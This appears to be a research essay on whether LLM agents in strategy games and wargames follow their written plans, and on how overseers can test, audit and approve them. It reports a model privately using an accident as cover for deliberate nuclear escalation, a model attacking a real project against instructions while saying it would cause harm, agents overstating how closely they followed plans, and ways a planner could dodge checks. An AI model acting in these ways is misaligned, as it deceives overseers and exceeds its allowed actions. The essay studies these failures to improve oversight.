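Payne's simulation also produces accidental mismatches. Whenever a model picks an action at the nuclear level, the program has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that is one to three steps harsher. The program tells the model whose action was changed that this was an accident, but the opponent sees only the harsher action. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

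In one game, GPT-5.2 faced defeat by Gemini as a deadline approached. On turn 19 it signalled an expanded nuclear campaign (725) and chose exactly that, but an accident turned the choice into strategic nuclear war (1000). GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as limited to military targets, but the game carried out an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The signal matched GPT-5.2's choice, so it was not false, although Gemini had no way of knowing that. The outcome doesn't count as a divergence either, because GPT-5.2 could not have stopped the accident once it had made its choice. Even with the full record, the case is easy to misread, because several of the paper's footnotes list strategic nuclear war as GPT-5.2's choice.

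Opponents also misread deliberate gaps between signals and actions. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signaled to "poor self-calibration". Payne treats this as a failure to imagine that Claude was doing it on purpose, but GPT-5.2 could not have determined which explanation was right from signals and actions alone.

The models sometimes exploited this uncertainty. After one accident, Claude reasoned privately that its opponent didn't know the escalation was unintended, and that this could provide cover for a deliberate move towards nuclear weapons. The opponent would see two escalations that looked deliberate, but an overseer who could read Claude's reasoning would know that the first was an accident.

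## Testing whether the plan governs the play

Comparing an agent's written plan with a log of its moves can show whether the two agree, but agreement doesn't prove that the plan affected the moves. For example, a controller that always stays where it is will match any plan to hold its position, even if it never received the plan.

### Agreement without influence

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained small neural networks to play simple games in pairs. Each agent picked a move, with payoffs set by a table, and could send the other agent messages that did not themselves change the payoffs. In some cases an agent's messages carried information about its own next move but had no effect on the other agent. Anyone who checked only whether messages matched moves would have wrongly concluded that the agents were communicating.

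A planner and a controller that both see an enemy army approaching may both choose to defend, even if the controller never reads the plan.

Comparing plans with moves can also miss a real influence. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other picks the best reply. The payoffs change at random every round, so the best reply to the same announcement also changes. Averaged over many rounds, announcements and replies look unrelated, even though the second agent uses every announcement it gets. Similarly, a controller told to take the high ground might go north on one map and south on another.

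Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message while keeping the situation fixed, then measuring how much the other agent's choice changes. Their measure gives more weight to messages that the sender was likely to send. This is awkward for testing a controller, because if the planner would always write "hold" in a given situation, the score there is zero, even if the controller would follow any order. A simpler test is to pick two goals and compare what the controller does under each.

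### Changing the plan while the game stays fixed

*Goal sensitivity* is the average difference between a controller's action probabilities under two goals at the same observation. For goals $g$ and $g'$ and saved observations $o_1, \dots, o_N$,

$$S(g, g') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{2} \sum_{a} \big|\, \pi_{\text{lo}}(a \mid o_i, g) - \pi_{\text{lo}}(a \mid o_i, g') \,\big|$$

The factor of one half puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. A result of 0 means the choice between the two goals makes no difference to the controller's actions, and a result of 1 means the controller never picks the same action under both goals.

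Suppose a tester saves two moments from the bridge game in which the units can only hold or attack. The planner had written "hold" both times. The tester now gives each of two invented controllers both goals:

| Controller and moment | Chance of holding when told "hold" | Chance of holding when told "attack" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient, enemy camp quiet | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Obedient, enemy troops gathering | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
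| Ignores its goal, enemy camp quiet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ignores its goal, enemy troops gathering | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The obedient controller's sensitivity is (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6, and the other controller's is 0. Their match logs would look the same because both hold 85% of the time on average under the planner's actual orders.

A high score doesn't prove that the controller follows the plan, because one that attacks when told to hold and holds when told to attack could also score 0.6. Semantic drift can produce something like this. The tester therefore also has to check the direction of the change, for instance by testing whether "hold" makes the moves that keep the commitment more likely.

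Low sensitivity isn't always a fault either. Any sensible controller dodges a grenade, whatever its goal, so the saved moments should be ones where the two goals call for different moves. A small effect can also matter. In the earlier example where the planner raised the defence score by 30%, an algorithm that chose at random in proportion to the scores would have a sensitivity of only about 0.06, but the effect could add up over thousands of moves.

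Many language-model controllers return a move without its probability, so the tester has to estimate the probability by asking repeatedly and counting how often each move is chosen. With few repeats, these frequencies can differ between goals by chance alone. If a controller ignores its goal and picks each of two moves half the time, ten tries per goal will give an apparent sensitivity of about 0.18 on average. The tester can estimate how much of a score is noise by comparing two batches of tries under the same goal.

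Researchers have run similar tests on game-playing controllers. Jacob and colleagues gave their controller random orders, and the TaskFrame experiment in *Minecraft* supplied hidden states for the wrong goal. Those experiments showed that the goal mattered, but they measured units trained and tasks completed rather than goal sensitivity, the change in move probabilities at a fixed moment. Designers who can save the game and call the controller separately could easily measure goal sensitivity.

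### When the controller misreads the game

A controller may fail to follow a goal because it has misread the situation. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in single-player games, including the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, with one language model as planner and another as controller. They kept the observation, the sub-goal and the controller the same and changed only some additional text.

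In some of these cases the sub-goal was impossible, and the controller should have handed control back to the planner. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 0.4% of the time without the additional text and 94.5% of the time when the text gave the relevant facts about the board. The rate was only 0.1% with random facts in the same format and 0.4% with irrelevant text of the same length, so the increase came from the content of the relevant facts. When the sub-goal was possible, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, made a useful first move 32.2% of the time without the relevant facts and 80.9% of the time with them.

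A test of goal sensitivity alone might have classed these controllers as disobedient, when their problem was an inaccurate view of the board. Li and colleagues found that the controller had failed to pursue a sub-goal in 31.1% of failed games, while the planner and controller had disagreed about the board at least once in 85.0%. The two also disagreed in 82.9% of the games where a language-model judge classified the controller as having pursued every sub-goal.

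The last two figures are less striking than they look, because a game counts if it contains even one disagreement. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 disagreed at 26.5% of handovers from one to the other. At that rate, if disagreements were independent, about 79% of games with five handovers would contain at least one disagreement.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as controller, giving both models the true state of the board reduced disagreement from 61.9% to 7.3% and raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. The true state also corrected mistakes that the two models shared, so these results don't show how much of the gain in success came from agreement.

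### Changing the plan for a whole run

The largest plan-swap experiment used programming agents and had no opponent. Liu and colleagues gave four models eight versions of the instructions for fixing software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix.

Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, followed this standard plan closely, but much of that was evidently its default behaviour. It did much the same with no plan. When the researchers removed the reproduction step from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often performed it anyway. When the researchers instead moved the step after the fix, Devstral-small still did it first.

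The plan had some influence. Both models performed the reproduction step less consistently under a plan that omitted it than with no plan. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading the code to fixing it when the reordered plan called for that, but it also tended to do so without a plan. Looking only at its runs under the reordered plan would therefore have overstated how much it followed the plan.

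Because these swaps changed the instructions from the start, the agents soon faced different situations. The results therefore show a plan's effect on a whole run, not on a single decision. The researchers also supplied the plans, and an agent might treat its own plan differently.

A tester can instead change one step partway through and rerun the rest. *CausalFlow* (2026) presents a method like this for finding steps in failed runs of language-model agents whose replacement turns failure into success. Replacing a planner's goal could show whether a bad plan lost a match. The tester would need a saved game and an opponent that can play on from the same point, which is practical with a program but hardly with a person. A single rerun could also succeed through luck, so the tester would need several reruns with the original goal for comparison.

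### Swapping one component

Replacing either the planner or the controller while keeping the other shows where an agent loses performance. The Cyberwheel experiment swapped planners this way, and Hu and colleagues had already swapped both components in their real-time strategy game. Some of Hu's planners and controllers took account of word order in an instruction, some used the words but ignored their order, and some treated each instruction as a single label, so that "build an archer" had nothing in common with "build two archers". Each planner-controller pair played against a controller that used no instructions.

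| Planner | Controller | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses word order | Uses word order | 57.9% | 30.5% |
| Uses word order | Ignores word order | 54.2% | 33.9% |
| Uses word order | Treats instructions as labels | 49.6% | 37.9% |
| Ignores word order | Uses word order | 50.5% | 37.1% |
| Treats instructions as labels | Uses word order | 43.1% | 41.1% |

Replacing the best planner with the worst lowered the win rate by 14.8 points, and replacing the best controller with the worst lowered it by 8.3. The controller without instructions won 41.2% of its games against a copy of itself, so the best controller gained almost nothing from the worst planner. The exact gaps may not mean much, because the same kind of planner won 49.7% of its games when it chose from 250 instructions instead of 500.

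A swap like this doesn't measure divergence. As in Cyberwheel, results can improve because the tactics are better as well as because the agent follows the plan more closely. A component may also do badly just because it learned to work with a different partner.

A cleaner version of the test gives the controller a plan known to be good. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, did this for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. They based the plans on steps that human experts had marked as essential. GPT-5 nano completed every step of the plan in 38.5% of tasks and succeeded at 36.4%. The plans averaged only three steps, so completing each step about 73% of the time would be enough to produce the 38.5% figure. About a third of the model's actions (34.2%) changed nothing on the page.

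Aghzal and colleagues scored the planning separately by comparing the model's plans with the human ones. The model's plans in ordinary language matched 60.6% of the human steps directly, split another 29.5% into smaller steps and left out 4.2%. Its plans in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what each step requires and changes, matched 67.7% and left out 2.2%.

Replanning once after a failure raised the success rate but made the plans less like the human ones. The PDDL plans now left out 14.5% of the human steps. Similarity to an expert's plan is therefore an imperfect guide to whether an agent can carry a plan out, though some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

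The researchers' method of scoring execution has a weakness. GPT-5 nano judged whether it and two competitors had completed each step and task, and it came out ahead. With the human plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. The researchers checked some judgements by hand, but a judge that was not also being tested would have been better.

In a game, a strong human player could write the plan and the controllers could try to carry it out. But the opponent's moves may make a good plan obsolete two turns later.

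### Predicting moves from the plan

A plan can govern the play and still be of little use for predicting it. For example, "Play aggressively" might change every move a controller makes without helping anyone guess the next one. To measure how useful a plan is for prediction, a tester can give it to an independent reader and ask them to predict the moves.

Some moves are easy to guess without a plan, so the score should count only the improvement. Let $q$ be the probability that the reader gives to the move $a_t$ that the agent went on to make. The average gain from the plan is

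$$G = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{q(a_t \mid o_t, \text{plan})}{q(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

If the plan raises the reader's probability for the actual move from 50% to 80%, the gain is 0.68 bits. If it lowers that probability to 20%, the gain is −1.32 bits, and the reader would have predicted the move better without the plan. Giving some readers a plan from a different match would show whether this particular plan helped or whether almost any plan would have.

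A plan can score well without causing the moves, because a planner that has learned what its controller usually does can forecast the moves accurately even if the controller never reads the plan. Such a plan would resemble the detective's record of what a shopper buys in Anscombe's example, rather than the list the shopper follows.

Hu and colleagues' data contain a version of this test in which a neural network predicts the orders of human players. The network's prediction error was lower when it could read the instructions, which is equivalent to giving the players' actual orders about 31% more probability on average. No published study seems to have tested how well people can predict a game agent's moves from its written strategy. Such a test would need only a set of plans, some saved positions and the moves that followed.

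### Automated judges

All of these tests need access to the agent or to willing readers. Overseers who have only the records of past runs can ask a language model to search those records for failures.

The Goal-Plan-Action (GPA) framework in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* assesses whether an agent followed its plan, along with six other criteria: whether it met the user's goal, made a good plan, chose suitable tools, used them correctly, took steps that made sense given the earlier ones, and avoided wasted effort. Separate language-model judges score different criteria, so an agent can get full marks for following its plan and none for the plan's quality.

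Its developers tested the judges on records of an agent that answers hard questions by searching the web. On 59 records, six judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked (95%) and correctly located 241 of them. A single judge with one general prompt found at most 154 (55%). Six judges also have more chances than one to raise a false alarm, and the 95% figure does not measure false alarms.

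The judge for plan adherence caught 89% of plan-adherence errors, but only 52% of its flags were right, which corresponds to 58 of 111. These rates also fit a count that covers only the 281 marked errors, so the mistaken flags seem to have fallen on errors of other kinds. If so, the figures don't show how often the judge would flag a correct step. The developers suggest that the human labels were incomplete, in which case some of the flags counted as mistaken were right. When the judge scored whole records on a three-level scale, it agreed with a person 86% of the time.

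*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) lists 14 failure modes, developed from 150 records of language models working in teams and then applied to a larger set of 1,642. Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action made up 13.2% of the failures in the larger set. This category covers more than divergence from a stated strategy, since an agent's action can contradict its reasoning even when it has no plan. A language model labelled the failures, with 94% accuracy against human labels and a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance agreement would have been about 74%, probably because most failure modes are absent from most records, so a guess of "absent" is usually correct.

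Newer lists classify failures differently. *AgentRx* (2026) assigns one category to the critical step, and one of its categories covers failure to follow either instructions or the agreed plan. In CivBench, that category would include both a model that ignored the researchers' playbook and a model that ignored its own diary. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) has a category for inconsistency between plan, action and outcome. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) has the broadest list, with 65 types, and 63% of the failures it draws from GitHub match none of the earlier 14 types. Many of these unmatched failures arose while people were building and maintaining agents, so the earlier types may cover more of the failures that occur during play.

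People agree on some of these judgements much more than on others:

| What the annotators decided | Study | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Which phase of bug-fixing an action belongs to | Liu and colleagues | 0.99 |
| Which category the critical failure belongs to | *AgentRx* | 0.89 |
| Which of 14 failure modes occurred | *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* | 0.88 |
| Which of four categories a failure mainly belongs to | *Repair or Resample?* | 0.62 |
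| Whether a run carried out its whole plan in order | *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* | 0.35 |

The studies used different records and different versions of kappa, and the 0.99 covers two people and an automatic labeller. Still, labelling a single action is plausibly easier than judging a whole plan. A checker for a game agent will probably be more reliable if it handles one commitment at a time and reads commitments from a fixed format, since the poker study showed that a program can badly misread a decision in free text.

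### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate checker can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that 5% of an agent's steps truly diverge from its strategy. A checker catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 8% of the other steps. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 diverge and the checker catches 45. It also flags 8% of the remaining 950, which is 76. The share of its alarms that are real is

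$$\frac{45}{45 + 76} \approx 37\%$$

A reviewer would have to look at 121 alarms to find 45 divergences, and would still miss five.

Catching more divergences would barely improve the reliability of the checker's flags. If it caught all 50, 40% of its flags would be correct. Halving the rate of wrong flags to 4% instead would bring that share to 54%, because steps that follow the plan far outnumber steps that diverge from it.

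The figure also depends on how common divergence is. If 20% of steps diverged, the original checker would be right 74% of the time. Developers often test checkers on records full of errors, as with the Goal-Plan-Action judges. The same checker will look worse on an agent that mostly follows its plan.

Opponents add to the false alarms by forcing legitimate changes of plan. Suppose 200 of the 950 innocent steps follow a new plan that the planner adopted after an enemy attack. A checker that still uses the old plan might flag half of them. It would raise 100 false alarms on these steps and 60 on the other 750, and only 22% of its alarms would be real. A checker can also raise false alarms when an agent fails to keep a commitment that an opponent has made impossible.

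### Recording changes of plan

The planner can prevent many of these false alarms by recording each change and its reason before the units act on it. In the bridge game, an entry might read: "Turn 4: ban on attacking withdrawn. Reason: most of the enemy's army left the far bank on turn 3." The checker can then compare each step with the plan in force at the time. If it flags steps under the new plan no more often than other innocent steps, the share of alarms that are real returns to 37%.

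The planner's stated reason for changing the plan helps a checker judge whether the change made sense. If the reason is that an army left on turn 3, for example, the checker can look in the game log to see whether it did. If it didn't, the planner either misread the game or wrote an excuse. Without the reason, the checker could see only that the plan had changed.

The entry needs a time stamp that the planner can't alter. Otherwise the planner could approve an attack after it happened, and the divergence wouldn't show in the record. Even then, a planner could avoid diverging by withdrawing each commitment just before breaking it. A reviewer should therefore also check how often the plan changes and how many of the reasons for those changes are sound.

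A controller that attacks without being told to leaves no such entry, so its attack is easier to identify. The reviewer can then load the saved game from just before the attack and run it several times with the order "hold" and several times with "attack". If the controller attacks equally often under both, its goal probably doesn't affect whether it attacks in that situation. If it reliably holds when told to, the reviewer should check whether it received the order to hold in the original game.

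## What a written plan can tell a human overseer

Rerunning a match with different orders requires access to the controller, and it can only explain an attack that has already happened. A person who must decide beforehand whether an agent may act often has little to go on except the plan. The argument for deciding from the plan alone runs as follows:

1. The agent takes too many actions, too quickly, for anyone to review them all.
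2. People can read the plan.
3. The plan determines the actions.
4. So approving the plan amounts to approving the agent's conduct.

*Osprey* (2025) describes a framework for operating particle accelerators in which a language model writes a complete plan before it uses any tool. Operators can then approve, edit or reject each step. An agent that picks one action at a time gives people fewer natural points to step in before it does something damaging or irreversible. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found a less formal version of this among programmers, who draft plans with their software agents partly to make later oversight easier.

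### Whether people can keep up

In a one-minute match of Electronic Arts' King of the Hill game, the planner's two agents take 1,500 actions between them, too many for anyone to approve one by one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same point about agents in general. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also notes that people review less carefully when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

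But reviewers can check a random sample of actions afterwards. If 1% of those 1,500 actions broke the plan, a sample of 100 would have nearly a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. If the agent made a single disastrous move, the sample would have only a 7% chance of including it, and the damage would already be done. Sampling is therefore better at finding repeated departures from the plan than rare disasters, and approval in advance would be most valuable for preventing those disasters.

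Plans can also arrive too quickly for a person to approve. The Electronic Arts planner chooses skills about 120 times in a one-minute match. A slower planner leaves more time, but if it changes the plan during a real-time match, the opponent keeps playing while the overseer reads. Plan approval is practical mainly when the plan rarely changes or the game can pause.

### Whether people can understand the plan

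A controller may receive something other than the plain-English plan, as in TaskFrame, where it gets a list of numbers instead of the written step. Even a short label can mislead, as "WinningWars" might in *Civilization V*. Designers can fix much of this by having the planner write definite commitments with deadlines and by sending controllers the same text that people read.

### Why the argument depends on the controllers

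The designer can slow the planner down if people can't keep up with its plans, or make it write more clearly if they can't understand them. Neither change helps if the controllers don't carry out the plans.

Let $d$ be the share of matches in which the agent diverges from an approved plan. Let $h_d$ be the share of those matches that end in harm, and $h_f$ the share that end in harm when the agent follows the plan. The overall share of harmful matches is

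$$H = d\,h_d + (1-d)\,h_f$$

Careful reading mainly lowers $h_f$, because the overseer can reject plans that would do harm if the agent followed them. Even if the overseer catches every such plan, so that $h_f$ is zero, 5% of matches will still end in harm if the agent diverges from its plan in 20% of matches and a quarter of those are harmful. An overseer could lower $d$ a little by approving only plans that are easy for the controllers to follow, but would first have to know which plans those are.

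Even a perfectly obedient controller might not make $h_f$ zero. If the plan is "Hold the bridge," units that burn a neighboring village while guarding the bridge haven't diverged from the plan, but the overseer never approved the burning. Approving a plan amounts to approving the conduct only if the plan settles everything the overseer might object to, and few plans do.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a command. Someone who approves "move the army to the northern ridge" can't see that the agent will send coordinates from the wrong map.

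Parts of an approved plan can also disappear. In the one-on-one strategy game of *Age of LLM* (2026), a model can take up to three actions per turn. The program lets the model retry a malformed response, but if one action in a well-formed response breaks a rule, the program silently discards that action. If an overseer approves an attack by a tank with an anti-aircraft escort, and the order for the escort breaks a rule, the tank attacks alone, which the overseer might never have approved.

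The claim that the plan determines the actions is more plausible for Osprey. Its operators approve individual steps, which leaves less for a controller to fill in, and running an accelerator involves no opponent trying to make the plan fail.

### What competition adds

An opponent normally sees an agent's moves but not its plan. Suppose the planner writes "hold the bridge" on every turn, but the controller chases any enemy scout that comes close. An opponent who notices this can send a scout, wait for the units to leave, and cross. After a few matches, the opponent could know more about how the controller behaves than an overseer who has read every plan.

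This also makes ordinary testing less reassuring. Let $d(s)$ be the chance that the controller diverges in situation $s$, and let $p(s)$ be how often that situation comes up in tests. The tests measure an average, but an opponent who can choose the situation can push the rate towards the maximum:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,d(s) \;\le\; \max_s d(s)$$

A controller told to hold a bridge might chase every scout that comes close but otherwise follow its plan. If a scout comes close in 1% of the test situations, the measured rate of deviation is 1%. Against an opponent who sends a scout in every match, the controller will abandon the bridge in every match.

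Some agents also learn from their opponents, so their strategy may change after an overseer has approved it. *STRATA* (2026) describes a multi-tier agent for real-time strategy games that keeps lessons from past matches. After playing an opponent that attacked early, the agent increasingly favoured production, defence and economic recovery. After playing a defensive opponent from the same starting point, it favoured expansion and attack. An overseer who had watched only the first set of matches would have had little idea how the agent would play after the second.

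Summary statistics can hide differences in how models play. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played a simplified race to develop AI, with moves labelled "safe" and "unsafe". Models that chose "unsafe" about equally often could still respond quite differently to an opponent's past moves or to falling behind.

Choosing between finished agents by win rate can favour those that ignore their plans, for the same reason that training on wins alone can. Suppose one version of an agent follows its plans and wins 60% of its matches, while another ignores them and wins 70%. If each plays 100 matches and the developer keeps the one with more wins, the developer will keep the version that ignores its plans about 92% of the time. With 1,000 matches each, this will almost always happen. More testing makes this choice more likely because the tests measure only wins.

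A win is also weak evidence that the agent followed its plan, and so were the tied win rates in Vox Deorum. Suppose an agent departs from its plan in 30% of its matches, winning 70% of those and 60% of the rest. It then does so in 33% of its wins and 24% of its losses. A developer who studies only the losses, as people tend to do, would estimate the rate of departure at 24% instead of 30% and miss 70% of the cases.

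### When plans still help

A written plan can still reveal a bad aim before the agent acts. If the planner writes "burn the village to draw out the defenders", the overseer can stop the agent without knowing anything about the controllers. A bad plan is a much stronger reason to refuse permission than a good plan is to grant it. But this check works only if the planner states its real aim in enough detail and the overseer has time to read it. A planner that deceives its opponents might give its overseers the same false account.

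Auditors can also compare a plan with the agent's conduct, which is especially useful in games because strange moves can be good ones. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus, a Meta agent for a version of *Diplomacy* without messages, moved into Austria's home territory early in one game. Players often treat that as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position. An auditor who sees only such a move can't tell whether it was a clever strategy or the controller ignored its orders, but a plan written before the move would help.

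An audit of this kind needs commitments that someone can check and a record of the agent's moves that comes from another source. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent asks for clarification when a plan leaves an important choice open, and reviews its results before reporting them. By default, ten tool calls or five minutes also trigger a review. The Electronic Arts controllers make ten moves in less than a second, so a game would need a different threshold. The agent also writes up its own reviews, which is a weakness when agents tend to describe their actions as closer to the plan than they were.

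Audits are most useful when mistakes are reversible or when the agent will play again. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when a person hears about an irreversible action only after the agent has taken it.

Another reply is that a controller with few permitted actions can't do much harm, whatever its plan. Automated air defences work partly on this principle. They complete engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance, as War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* explains. The overseer approves these limits, and the controller can stay within them without following a plan.

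However, limiting an agent's actions is enough only if the overseer could tolerate the worst sequence of permitted actions. A short list can still contain a terrible option. The models in Payne's nuclear crises had 30 options, including strategic nuclear war. Actions that look harmless individually can also add up. The Cyberwheel controller can only place a decoy, isolate a machine or do nothing, but by isolating one machine per step it could in principle cut off a 15-machine network in 15 steps.

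Designers can also limit how long the agent acts before someone checks on it. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, recommends this because language-model agents accumulate errors over long sequences of actions. The Singapore Consensus would relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That makes sense for routine work, but an agent that was reliable against past opponents may be unreliable against a new opponent that has studied its moves.

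### Asking the agent before it acts

An overseer who doubts a plan could question the agent directly, but an October 2026 investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that the agent's answers may not be a reliable guide to its conduct either. In July, AISI was testing models' cybersecurity skills under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", giving them internet access and disabling some safety filters. During the test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the exercise.

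Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. As they added more, the model more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it attacked no less often, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

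The model often gave poor reasons for treating the target as simulated, so its written reasoning could have misled an overseer too. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked after saying that an attack would do harm, although the gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

This investigation gives overseers a reason not to treat an agent's sensible answer to a direct question as evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task. It compared what one model said with what that model did. It doesn't estimate how often game-playing agents depart from their plans, because all the replays were cybersecurity tasks and no planner was directing separate controllers.

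### Strategic conflicts

These problems matter more when the game is meant to inform real decisions. The position paper *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) discusses open-ended wargames, where players can attempt anything and someone has to rule on what happens. A language model can do both jobs, so its words may determine both what a country attempts and whether the attempt succeeds.

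Matlin identifies five ways in which such games can fail:

- **Decision laundering**, which suggests that a choice gains authority it hasn't earned by passing through a game.
- **Adjudication opacity**, where people presumably can't see why the model ruled as it did.
- **Role collapse**, where the model apparently stops keeping its roles separate, such as those of player and referee.
- **Escalation-through-adjudication**, where the rulings make the crisis worse.
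- **Failure of strategic imagination**, which would include missing moves that a real adversary might make.

Escalation through rulings is especially hard for an overseer to foresee from written plans, because every player could follow a cautious plan and the game could still end in a war that no plan called for.

Matlin concludes that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable *safety case*. UK AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. If people oversee an agent by reading its plans, its safety case would have to include evidence that the plans determine its actions. Until a safety case exists, Matlin would use these wargames only to stress-test models that might influence decisions.

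*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) concluded that a comprehensive safety case for a frontier model did not yet seem feasible, though a case for one narrow use may be easier to make. Test results alone would not be enough for such a case. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations must allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. For example, a planner that recognises a test might write more cautious plans than it would in a real conflict.

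Other writers disagree about what such wargames can teach. Payne thinks they could be a powerful tool for exploring crises if researchers can establish where models do and don't reason like people. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, reply that the games provide data about models, not about the human behaviour that drives conflict. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model would capture how strange people are, even if it could mirror their decisions.

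They also disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie point to training text full of coercion and deterrence theory. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* suggests that the game's objectives may be responsible instead. It supports including AI players in wargames because AI is likely to inform national security decisions. Like Matlin, it favors using the games to find out how models behave under stress. *Age of LLM* gives some support to the idea that a game's design can make models look reckless. It withdrew an earlier claim about a "failure of deterrence" among its models because the game resolved missile launches in secret.

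According to War on the Rocks' essay on the kill chain, a targeting system running Anthropic's Claude helped generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The essay argues that armed forces can't keep their present form of human oversight at the speed these systems work, and should decide now which judgements humans must still make.

### Who answers for conduct outside the plan

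Suppose an overseer approves "hold the bridge and do not attack before turn 10", and the units attack on turn 4. The person responsible could be the interface's designer, the controller's trainer or the overseer.

The designer should be held responsible if part of the order never reached the controller, as with the condition that SwarmBrain's command format couldn't express. An overseer reading the English plan would have seen nothing wrong, but the designer could have found the omission by comparing the plans with the commands.

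If the order arrived and the controller attacked because its training rewarded kills, the trainer should be held responsible. So should a trainer who chose the most successful version without checking whether it followed orders. The opponent's provocation is no excuse, because trainers can expect provocation in adversarial games.

The overseer should answer for what the plan contained and for what it obviously left open. Someone who approves a plan to "win by any means" is responsible for what happens to the village, even if the plan never mentioned it. An overseer who approved the plan after seeing test results that showed the controller chases scouts also shares responsibility for what followed.

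An overseer who can only approve or reject a one-sentence plan has little control over conduct the plan doesn't mention. They shouldn't be held responsible for everything the agent does, even though theirs may be the only human decision made during the match. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) says that accountability and control should both stay with the human, but an overseer can be held accountable without having control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists what real oversight requires, including the ability to inspect evidence, change the plan, pause the agent and restore a safe state.

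Sometimes the fault lies in the combination. A controller that worked well with its original planner may respond badly to a new one, as may have happened when Llama replaced the trained planner in Cyberwheel. The designer and the trainer could each have done their job properly. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for maintaining oversight across the whole chain. That seems right in these cases, because the operator chose to combine the parts and could have tested them together before the match.
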